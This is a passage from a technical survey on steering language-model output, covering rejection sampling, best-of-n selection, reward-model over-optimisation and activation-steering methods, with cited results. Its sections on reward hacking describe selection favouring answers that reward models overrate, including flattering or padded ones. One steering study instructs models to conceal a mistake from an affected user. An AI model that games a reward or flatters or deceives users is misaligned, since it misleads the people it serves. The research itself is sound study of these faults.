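Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Suppose A has probability 0.9 and 90 equally likely continuations, while B has probability 0.1 and only one. Squaring the probability of each whole text and normalising gives B 53%. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares and normalises the probabilities at each token, which gives B only 1.2%.

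*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two targets and combines them with a reward. The method writes drafts in blocks at a low temperature and copies those with high rewards. It then rewrites some of the weak duplicates, sampling possible continuations to judge whether each change is an improvement. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 87.8% of HumanEval programming problems and 78.4% of MATH500 mathematics problems, and did better than best-of-n. Part of the gain may come from favouring texts to which the model already assigns high probability, so the results don't show how much correcting local distortion helps.

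## When does resampling fail or degrade the text?

Resampling fails when the model almost never writes the wanted text, because too many outputs must be discarded. It can also make answers worse if bad answers score highest. In the cases researchers describe, the chosen answers are usually fluent but wrong or padded. Selection can also make outputs more alike.

### The cost of rare outputs

If the unmodified model shows a behaviour with probability p, rejection sampling needs 1/p outputs on average to get one example. A behaviour that appears in one in a million stories therefore takes a million stories on average to find, or 500 million tokens at 500 tokens per story.

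It is also hard to know when to stop resampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n samples reveal very little about a probability far below 1/n. If 10,000 stories contain no example, the true rate could be one in 100,000 or one in 10²⁰, and more sampling would be practical only in the first case.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can seem safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information after release, because rare behaviours appear when a model answers enough requests. A one-in-a-million behaviour would turn up about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Those occurrences matter to the company running the model, but they don't help someone who wants the behaviour in answer to one prompt.

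Adaptive rejection sampling can reduce the number of wasted samples by avoiding outputs already found to be invalid. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) tested this on tasks such as writing test files for the database program SQLite, and in some cases the method still rejected more than 99% of outputs after 1,000 samples. The paper's improved version cut the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, which means about 3 to 20 attempts per valid output instead of more than 100.

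### Long outputs with many requirements

Resampling can fail when a text must meet many requirements at once. Suppose a story must meet 20 requirements, and the model meets each one half the time, independently of the others. The chance that a sample meets all 20 is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, even though no single requirement is difficult.

Choosing block by block avoids most of this computation if the software can check each requirement early. Suppose a story has 20 paragraphs with one requirement each, and the software generates each paragraph repeatedly until one passes. If that takes two attempts on average, the software writes an average of 40 paragraphs in total. Checking only whole stories would require about 21 million. Both methods give the same distribution of stories in this example because the chance of meeting a requirement doesn't depend on the earlier paragraphs.

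Real requirements are rarely so separate. In a detective story, the software can't check whether the ending explains the clues until it has an ending. Until then, it has to rely on a scorer for partial texts, whose errors can build up from block to block. The remedy in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* is to backtrack, occasionally erasing some of the text and writing it again. The paper proves that this can limit the growth of errors under certain assumptions about the scorer.

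### Does the model know any good answers?

Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to good answers. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C, which is higher when coverage is worse. If q is the distribution of answers we want and π is the base model's distribution, C is the average of q(y)/π(y) over answers drawn from q. If q is the base model restricted to its good answers, and these have total probability p, then C = 1/p. For example, if the good answers are stories with a carrot, and one in fifty of the base model's stories has one, C is 50.

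In several fields where software can check answers, the share of problems solved by at least one sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 therefore solves about as many extra problems as going from 10 to 100.

Sometimes the gains from resampling stop sooner. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) tested a model that writes computer-checked proofs. Doubling the number of independent samples from 32 to 64 solved no more theorems, while giving the model different proof outlines kept producing new proofs. The paper concludes that the model is stuck in a narrow range of proof strategies. The remaining theorems might have needed hundreds of samples, but changing the prompt was a better use of the same budget.

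### Why more draws can make the answer worse

Few goals for prose can be tested exactly, the way a computer can check a proof, so the score for each answer usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. The more answers best-of-n draws, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

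Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the smaller models to choose among up to 60,000 answers, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

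As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell. The gain over the unmodified model followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β (here just constants) depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 100, or 3.6 nats, selection would become worse than no selection only at about 5 million draws. The researchers chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

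Random errors in the score don't by themselves explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average in expectation, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the score must be systematically wrong near the top. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from data in which longer answers are better, and continues to reward length after it has stopped helping.

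A small fault at the top is enough. Suppose a score ranks answers perfectly except that the top 5% are worthless, and that the true quality of every other answer equals its percentile:

| n | Average percentile by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The score keeps improving while quality collapses, because 64 draws almost always include at least one of the worthless answers. Khalaf and colleagues proved that average true quality under best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows, so if it rises and then starts to fall, drawing more outputs will never raise it again. They call the turning point the hacking threshold.

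Huang and colleagues show how this problem interacts with coverage. Let ε now be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the base model's answers. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the average true reward that best-of-n loses compared with the desired answers is at most

C/n + ε√n

The first term falls because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term follows because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε², and its square root is at most ε√n.

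With C = 50 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 1.07 at n = 50, 0.32 at n = 464 and 1.01 at n = 10,000. If rewards run from 0 to 1, only the middle value is a useful guarantee. Huang and colleagues also proved that no method working from samples and their scores can guarantee a loss much below ε√C, which is about 0.07 here, so the reward model's errors matter more when good answers are rarer.

### Where does quality turn down in practice?

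Whether resampling fails or degrades the text depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with their own chi-squared method, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with no selection.

| Size of the reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
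| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the smallest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. With the two largest, best-of-n helped a lot and the correction added nothing. The comparison also favours the correction, because the researchers tuned its penalty but kept n fixed.

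Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used the same 1.4-billion-parameter reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a small Llama model. Their remedy, caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When that network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so they subtract a penalty from its score based on the size of the error. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

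| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, but caution, which favors familiar-looking answers, improved results on all three tests. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best.

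Averages can hide an increase in bad answers. Using 1,000 prompts from a set of film reviews, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) counted the unacceptable answers that a reward model rated as good. The count rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, even though average quality improved.

### Choosing n, or a better score

The simplest correction is to stop before the turning point. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs that have both the ordinary score and a trusted one, perhaps from human judges or a much larger model. It calculates the n at which the trusted score peaks. For soft best-of-n, it keeps n fixed and calculates how strongly to favour higher scores.

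One experiment made the score wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50 samples, tuned soft best-of-n gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning also avoided the decline in true reward with small reward models trained on imperfect labels. Where a reward model was wrong from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

The quality of the reward model affects how many draws best-of-n can take before the text gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports higher gold scores with larger reward models and with more training data, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of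 n, so ten times as many comparisons might justify up to ten times as many draws. When about a third of the labels were wrong, the best achievable quality still grew with the amount of data roughly as the theory predicts.

### Fluent but wrong, padded or flattering

These declines don't have to involve bad prose. Gao and colleagues print the answers their method chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 1, the answer was a confused passage about mussels and clams. With n = 10, it was "A sponge", which is right. With n = 100, it was a readable sentence about tornadoes, and with n = 30,000, a polished one about potholes. The gold model was wrong too, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge. In this example, selection removed the incoherent text and then replaced a correct answer with fluent wrong ones.

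Yu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a math problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the correct answer is 100 pounds. The reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 set out its reasoning in clear numbered steps but halved the wrong number and arrived at 50. With caution, that answer dropped to 996th.

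Padding and flattery come from known faults in reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists several, including higher scores for answers that are longer, that agree with the user, or that cover everything vaguely and superficially. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n makes flattery more common if flattering answers are over-represented among the top-scoring ones. Suppose 10% of all answers flatter the user, but 30% of the top-scoring 5% do. Best-of-16 then returns a flattering answer about 21% of the time, and best-of-64 about 29%.

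*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one of these faults can make another worse. It cites evidence that training a model to exploit a reward model's bias toward length also increases flattery, and vice versa. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections for length often overcorrect and harm results. Some of the link between length and score is legitimate, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

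Resampling could still return broken text, because the limit on how often it does so guarantees nothing when the number of samples, n, is as large as 8,192. Returning broken text would require the reward model to rank it first, which the model's training comparisons should discourage. The published examples are consistent with this expectation, but the experiments graded correctness or overall quality rather than fluency, so they don't show how often a broken text is ranked first.

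Selection can also improve the prose. *ModeX* (2026) chooses the most typical of several outputs without a reward model. The news summaries it rejected were often repetitive, wordy or inaccurate, while the ones it chose were concise.

### Loss of variety

Best-of-n can make a model's stories less varied even if each one is fluent, which may matter to someone who asks for many of them. With the same prompt and scoring function, it keeps returning outputs from the top of the same ranking. The density nvⁿ⁻¹ from the proof of the KL formula implies that the chance of two returned outputs being identical rises by a factor of about n²/(2n − 1), which is 8.3 for n = 16. If a model had 1,000 equally likely stories, two ordinary samples would match 0.1% of the time and two best-of-16 outputs about 0.8% of the time.

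Across different prompts, the loss of variety may be too small to notice. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) calculated the type-token ratio over a whole set of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B. Best-of-2 raised the ratio from 0.100 to 0.103 with one type of watermark (a hidden pattern that identifies machine-written text) and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. However, two draws are the mildest possible selection, and the ratio measures vocabulary, so it wouldn't detect stories that repeat a plot in different words.

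*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) measured how many distinct outputs a model produced from the same prompt. The model completed bracket sequences ten times for each of 100 prompts, while software rejected bad tokens and sometimes backtracked. On average, 5.52 of the ten completions were distinct, compared with 5.84 for ordinary sampling and 5.47 when the software excluded the least likely tokens. The results varied too much between prompts for these differences to mean much, and the experiment didn't test prose.

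The larger loss of variety may occur before selection, when the model generates the candidates. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how varied the content was. Instruction-tuned models produced much less varied stories than base models, and the larger tuned models were usually the least varied. Even when a tuned model was asked to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories together, its stories were still much less varied than those of the base models. Sampling such a model a hundred times may therefore produce far fewer than a hundred meaningfully different candidates.

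## Can edits be made to preserve fluency?

Edits can preserve fluency much better than adding a fixed vector at every token does, often with little or no loss of control. Researchers have changed when the software edits, how far it moves an activation, which part of the network it edits, and whether it accepts the resulting token. These methods change the edit itself, whereas Luo and colleagues' diffusion repair cleans up the activation afterward. Only two of the seven studies below counted repetition, so the evidence that the edits still work is stronger than the evidence that the text stays fluent.

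### Editing only some tokens

A vector that steers against toxic language has nothing useful to do in a sentence about gardening. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore scale the edit separately for each token:

h → h + gαv

The number g runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a classifier that estimates how closely the activation resembles those of toxic text. The researchers trained one classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

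No method was allowed to raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lower accuracy on the MMLU exam by more than 3%. The table shows the lowest toxicity that difference-of-means steering reached within those limits.

| Model | No steering | Same strength everywhere | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

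The adaptive version met the goal better, with a similar loss of fluency. It also outperformed three earlier methods that adapt the edit to the input.

However, the fluency check can't detect loops, because the model only predicts existing text. That text is also harmless, so g should be close to 0 and the edit almost off. The check is useful for measuring how well the method leaves ordinary text alone, but it provides little evidence of how the model writes when the edit is on.

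An example from the same paper suggests that this matters. The researchers steered a model away from bananas rather than offensive text, so that they wouldn't have to print the latter. After a fairy-tale opening about an old man with two sons, ordinary steering made the model write about programming, while with adaptive steering it continued with an old man and his children. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, one of the adaptive edits made the model write about a monkey that "lives in the file". The adaptive edits in this example used twice the overall strength of the ordinary ones.

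A simpler approach is to choose the tokens at random. *A Coin Flip Per Token* edits the activations at each token with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from editing all of them. Steering towards fear or sadness needed more frequent edits, and p = 0.7 kept over 75% of the effect. On Gemma 2 2B, steering towards fear raised the probability of that emotion by 0.108 at p = 0.5, less than half the increase of 0.251 at p = 0.9.

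This study measured repetition as the share of three- and four-word sequences that recur. On Gemma, both this share and perplexity rose as the number of edited tokens increased.

Editing fewer tokens weakens the edit overall, so lowering α might have worked just as well. The main comparison kept α fixed and doesn't settle this. But the constant-bonus calculation for last-layer edits gives a reason why skipping tokens could be better. If "carrot" again gets a bonus of 6, halving the bonus has a different effect from skipping half the tokens:

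| Unmodified probability of "carrot" | Bonus of 6, every token | Bonus of 3, every token | Bonus of 6, half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, before the first carrot | 29% | 2% | 14% |
| 5%, after several carrots | 95% | 51% | 50% |

The last column gives the average over edited and unedited tokens. Both weaker edits make another carrot about equally likely once the story has several, but the random edit is seven times as likely as the other to introduce the first one. When the edit is at an earlier layer, edited activations can still affect the tokens that the software leaves unedited, through attention, which may be why so much of the effect remains.

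All these results used three safeguards. The software restored each activation's original length, kept its component along the steering vector within a set range, and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. Perplexity fell from about 82 to 30, and repetition also fell, when all three were switched on together, so these results aren't evidence that restoring the length works by itself. The repetition penalty may account for much of the drop in repetition, since it reduces repetition in unedited models too.

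### Moving an activation only as far as necessary

Adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same distance, even one that already expresses the trait strongly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) instead measures how far each activation h already lies along the steering direction v. If v has length 1, this is the dot product ρ = v·h. The method edits a token's activation only if ρ is below a boundary m, which comes from a classifier trained on examples with and without the trait.

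They tested two rules for how far to move it:

- The target rule moves the activation to a fixed position s, typical of text with the trait: h → h + (s − ρ)v.
- The mirror rule moves it to the same distance on the other side of the boundary: h → h + 2(m − ρ)v. A strength setting can make this move shorter or longer.

Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the target at 5. Here is where three activations end up, compared with adding a fixed vector of length 6:

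| Starting position | Fixed vector | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 7.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

All three methods treat the first activation the same way. The fixed vector pushes the other two activations far past the target, although one of them needed no edit.

Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They instructed the models either to conceal a mistake from the user it affected or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. A judge model scored the text from 0 to 100 on the trait being restored and on coherence, which included grammar and fluency.

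In single replies from Llama, the fixed vector did about as well as the new rules. Honesty scores ranged from about 62 to 77 across the three methods, and coherence scores from 87 to 89. The results were similar partly because the researchers had chosen settings that kept coherence to at least 90% of its normal level. The fixed vector was more sensitive to the choice of layer and strength, so a small tuning mistake would do more harm.

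The methods differed more clearly in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion. They counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had already appeared. All three methods restored the traits, but repetition was highest with the fixed vector and lowest with the mirror rule. In the honesty conversations, repetition under the mirror rule stayed close to that of an unedited model with honest instructions. With the fixed vector, coherence also declined over the ten turns about compassion.

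These counts compare each turn with earlier ones, so they would miss a loop within a single reply, but the coherence score should catch it. Together, the two measures make this some of the best evidence that an edit can meet its goal without making the text repetitive.

The table helps to explain why the target rule lowered performance on general tests. When the researchers steered Llama towards honesty, activations from ordinary questions often fell near or below the boundary, and the target rule moved them all the way to the target. The mirror rule barely moves activations near the boundary, and it preserved general performance best. It may be slightly less effective at increasing honesty, though. On MASK, a standard honesty test, it raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 75.5%, while the target rule raised it to 81.2%.

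### Limiting the change in next-token probabilities

The software can also judge an edit by its effect on the output, lowering α whenever the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities passes a limit. One way is to try several strengths. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, take the largest α from a fixed list for which

KL(π‖q) ≤ ε

where q gives the edited probabilities and ε is the limit.

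The researchers used this to steer agents, models that complete tasks by issuing commands, with vectors built from past successes and failures on similar tasks. In a simulated online shop, steering Qwen3 8B with an ordinary difference of means cut its average score from 46.3 to 20.7, while their method raised it to 48.2. In a simulated household, their method raised the success rate from 39.6% to 56.7%, while the ordinary vector raised it to 47.0%. Their method therefore achieved the goal at least as well as the ordinary vector, but the two methods used different vectors as well as different strengths, and no test isolated the effect of the KL limit. The researchers also did not measure fluency or repetition in the text.

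Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, calculate a safe strength in advance. Their derivation has three steps:

1. For any change in the logits, KL(π‖q) is at most a quarter of its squared length.
2. For a steering vector of length 1, the logits change by at most aα + ½Lα². Here a is how fast they change at the start of the edit, and L limits how much that rate can vary along the way.
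3. It follows that KL(π‖q) ≤ ¼(aα + ½Lα²)², and the largest safe α is roughly the one that brings the right-hand side up to ε.

If L is 0, this gives α = 2√ε/a. With a = 0.2 and their limit of 0.001 nats, α could be at most 0.32. Doubling α would require allowing four times the divergence.

They used the method to make models write shorter reasoning before answering mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a Llama-based reasoning model went from 2,610 tokens per answer to 850, while its accuracy changed from 89.1% to 89.3%. On another model, accuracy started to fall when the researchers increased the strength to near the α that the formula had recommended. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about fluency, because a model stuck in a loop would rarely reach the right answer, but one whose reasoning was clumsy or ungrammatical still could. The software also applied a repetition penalty, and the researchers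 didn't count repetition.

The limit is less reliable in practice than in the proof. Azizi and colleagues estimate a from the median of 50 activations and L from their 95th percentile, so some tokens will exceed the limit. The proof also considers an edit to only one activation, whereas steering every token changes the earlier activations that attention uses. With a limit of 0.001 nats, under the formula, the odds between any two tokens can change by only about 9% at each step. That seems small for an edit that removed two-thirds of the reasoning, so the real changes may have been larger.

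A KL limit can also block harmless edits. Doubling the probability of "carrot" in the gardener example would exceed this one almost a hundredfold.

### Editing a few attention heads

Another approach is to edit a smaller part of the network. Each attention layer contains several heads, which independently read earlier tokens and add their outputs to the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspected that steering the residual stream harms the text because a vector taken from it mixes the wanted trait with unrelated information from all the earlier layers, so they looked for the heads where the trait first appears.

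They built difference-of-means vectors for six personas, such as evil, humorous and passionate, at many points in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vector's direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed stable. They scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution and the layer's whole persona vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for every persona.

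As a check, the researchers told Qwen to adopt a persona, then set the outputs of the high-scoring heads in a few layers to zero. The persona faded, but Qwen remained coherent and kept its general knowledge. Removing random heads did not make the persona fade.

They then compared edits to the three heads with edits to the residual stream and to the layer's whole attention output. A judge model scored each answer's persona and coherence from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers averaged the strongest persona score it could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. When they made Qwen humorous, the average was 60.7 for the three heads and 17.8 for the usual edit to the residual stream at the end of a layer. Across adding and removing all six personas, the three heads did best in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. Because every method had to meet the same coherence requirement,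 a weaker edit can't explain the three heads' advantage.

The exceptions were attempts to make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. For invented facts, editing the heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for editing the residual stream just after attention. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour involves more of the network than style does. In two larger models, they found such heads in several layers instead of one, so editing three heads may not be enough in those models.

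The same study found that coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when the researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Amplifying an extreme persona pushes the model towards text it rarely writes, while suppressing one pushes it back towards its usual style. This fits the off-distribution hypothesis and may help explain why Macocco and colleagues had more success removing toxicity than adding concepts. A strength that is safe for suppressing a trait may therefore be too high for adding it.

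Standard tests often missed the collapse. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was incoherent, and perplexity had no clear relation to coherence. Izawa and colleagues didn't count repetition, but their judge read the outputs and should have detected loops. The judge's coherence score also penalised invented facts, so it measures more than fluency and is especially hard to interpret for the persona that makes facts up.

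### Checking each edited token

The last approach uses the unedited model as a check that can reject the result of the edit. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, used it to make models follow instructions such as "do not use any commas". Each earlier token has a vector called a key, which attention uses to determine how much to read from that token. Instead of adding a vector, their edit multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 so that the model pays more attention to the instruction.

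For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the unedited model and finds the two most likely tokens. If the second is less than half as likely as the first, it skips the edit.
2. Otherwise, it edits all the layers and finds the edited model's most likely token.
3. It accepts the edit if the unedited model considers that token at least half as likely as its own first choice.
4. If not, it halves the number of edited layers, keeping those where the edit has the most influence, and tries again.
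5. If no version passes, it uses the unedited probabilities.

The test in step 3 is

π(edited top token) ≥ β × π(original top token)

with β = 0.5. In the gardener example, the unedited model gave "basket" 0.70 and "carrot" 0.20, so the software would skip the edit. If the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.40, it would accept "carrot".

The share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. Two earlier methods that edit attention reached about 76% after tuning. The check also prevented a loss of accuracy. When the model had to solve mathematics problems and give the answers in a fixed format, one of the earlier methods achieved the format 98.9% of the time but cut correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%. With the check, the model used the format 99.1% of the time and got 86.9% of the answers right. Adding the same check to the two earlier methods improved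 their results too.

A judge model rated the writing quality at 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39 without steering and 4.24 and 4.33 for the earlier methods. Human raters also found the text about as good as the unedited model's. The method therefore met the goal more strongly with no visible loss of quality, though Kang and Kim didn't measure repetition.

They also tried replacing the probability ratio with a limit on KL divergence, or on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that treats the two distributions symmetrically. They tested these on part of the instruction-following benchmark, with three runs for each setting:

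| Test for accepting an edit | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|
| No steering | 72.6% |
| KL divergence | 74.3% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 74.8% |
| Probability ratio | 78.2% |

Kang and Kim's explanation is that KL divergence adds up changes over the whole vocabulary. Many small changes to unlikely tokens can push it over the limit, even if the token the model will write is fine. The usual size of the divergence also varies with context, so it is hard to choose one limit for every token.

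Two invented cases show how the tests can give opposite results. In the first, the unedited model gives "basket" a probability of 0.50, "carrot" 0.40 and everything else 0.10, and the edit changes these to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 0.58 nats. In the second, "basket" has 0.20, five other sensible words have 0.15 each and the ungrammatical "of" has 0.05. The edit raises "of" to 0.20, making it the most likely word, and shrinks the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.14 nats. A KL limit of 0.3 would reject the first edit, which is good, and accept the second, which is bad. The ratio test does the opposite, because "carrot" was originally 80% as likely as the top word and "of" only 25%.

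The ratio test suits Kang and Kim's experiments because their software always picks the most likely token, which is the one the test checks. If the software sampled from the edited probabilities instead, it could pick an implausible token that the test hadn't checked.

This method uses the propose-and-test structure of rejection sampling but reverses the roles. The edited model proposes a token that should serve the goal, and the unmodified model checks whether the token is plausible. If every proposal fails, the output at that step is the token the unmodified model would have produced.

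Like other token-by-token filters, the check doesn't consider the text as a whole. It should make loops harder to start, but it can't stop one that the unedited model would also continue. After "Carrots are carrot, carrots are", for example, the unedited model may also rank "carrot" first, because repeated text is so predictable.

The check also limits which goals an edit can reach. Following an instruction about format often takes only a small push towards a token that is already likely. But if the goal is to mention a carrot in an unrelated story, and "carrot" has a probability of 0.1% where "basket" has 70%, the check will reject "carrot" however strong the edit is. The story will stay fluent but won't mention a carrot.

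## How do edits and resampling compare on the same task?

Few researchers have compared edits with resampling on the same task. In the one comparison where people rated fluency and both approaches met the goal about equally often, the edited text was clearly less fluent. Newer methods edit the activations and then choose the best of many drafts. Their final texts are no more repetitive than those from best-of-n sampling, but these methods shift the model's probabilities much further, and choosing the best draft may hide broken ones.

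### Reranking, editing, or both

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) tested activation edits, resampling, and the two combined on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The model continued openings such as "The potato" with the goal of fitting a given topic or sentiment. They scored topic using the probability of words from a list, such as "laboratory" for science, and sentiment using a small classifier trained on film reviews.

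At each token, the edit adjusted the keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens, rather than adding a fixed steering vector. It moved them in the direction that raised the score, in 3 to 10 small steps. To protect fluency, it also penalized KL divergence and blended the edited token probabilities with the original ones.

For resampling, the software generated ten drafts, discarded repetitive ones and kept those with the highest scores. People rated fluency from 1 to 5 and judged success by comparing texts in pairs.

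| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draft | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of the ordinary drafts | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| One edited draft | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Best of the edited drafts | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The sentiment results allow a nearly fair comparison because editing and resampling succeeded about equally often. The edited texts scored 0.86 points lower for fluency, and with 90 texts per version, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Perplexity did not reflect this gap and was slightly better (lower) for the edited texts, at 41.8 compared with 44.6 for the resampled ones.

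For negative text, resampling did better than editing on both measures, with 54.8% success against 37.8% and fluency of 3.71 against 2.84. For positive text, editing succeeded more often than resampling (41.5% against 28.1%) but produced less fluent text (2.74 against 3.59). Only 3.7% of ordinary drafts were positive. At that rate, ten drafts have about a 31% chance of including a positive one, so a better classifier would hardly have helped resampling.

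On topics, editing more than quadrupled the success rate and lowered fluency by only 0.21 points. But the comparison put resampling at a disadvantage, because the software kept the top three of every ten drafts. If 11.1% of ordinary drafts are on topic, ten drafts include 1.1 on average, so even with perfect scoring, no more than 37% of the chosen texts could be on topic.

The loss of fluency also varied by topic. Editing towards military subjects raised success from 4% to 19% with no loss of fluency, while editing towards religion raised it from 5% to 57% and cut fluency from 3.66 to 3.20.

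Stronger edits again caused repetition loops. With science as the topic and "The potato" as the prompt, the model wrote readable text at the usual strength of 0.01 but repeated "experiment" over and over at 0.05. In other examples, switching the edit off after 20 tokens prevented the loop. Dathathri and colleagues also weakened the edit where a word from the list was unlikely, because they wanted such a word to appear at least once and not at every token.

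Choosing among edited drafts raised fluency for sentiment from 2.79 to 3.29, recovering much of what the edit had lost. It also nearly doubled the success rate. Editing and resampling therefore work well together, but the fluency of a selected text can be a poor guide to how much damage the edit usually does.

### How the KL cost of an edit adds up

The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so KL divergence adds up along the text:

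KL(q‖π) = Σ (average KL divergence at token t), summed over all tokens t

where each average is over the beginnings that the edited model writes.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, work out the cost at one token for an edit just before the output layer. If u is the added vector and W the output matrix, the edit adds δ = Wu to the logits and so reweights each token by exp(δ). Its KL divergence is

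KL = (average of δ under q) − ln(average of exp(δ) under π)

Let m be the average of δ under the original probabilities and V its variance. For a small edit, the first term is about m + V and the second about m + V/2, so

KL ≈ V/2

The cost is half the variance of the logit changes.

Suppose an edit raises the logit of one word by 1 and leaves the others alone. If the word has probability p, the variance of the logit change is p(1 − p), and the KL divergence from the original distribution is about half that. This is about 0.08 nats where "carrot" has a probability of 0.2, and about 0.00005 nats where it has a probability of 0.0001. Over 200 tokens, the totals are about 16 nats and 0.01 nats. If the edit instead raises every logit by 1, the divergence is zero, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two edit vectors of equal length can therefore change the output distribution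 by very different amounts.

The formula is an approximation. At p = 0.2 the exact value is 0.109 nats, so the estimate is about a quarter too low even for this modest edit.

### Editing with a penalty on KL divergence

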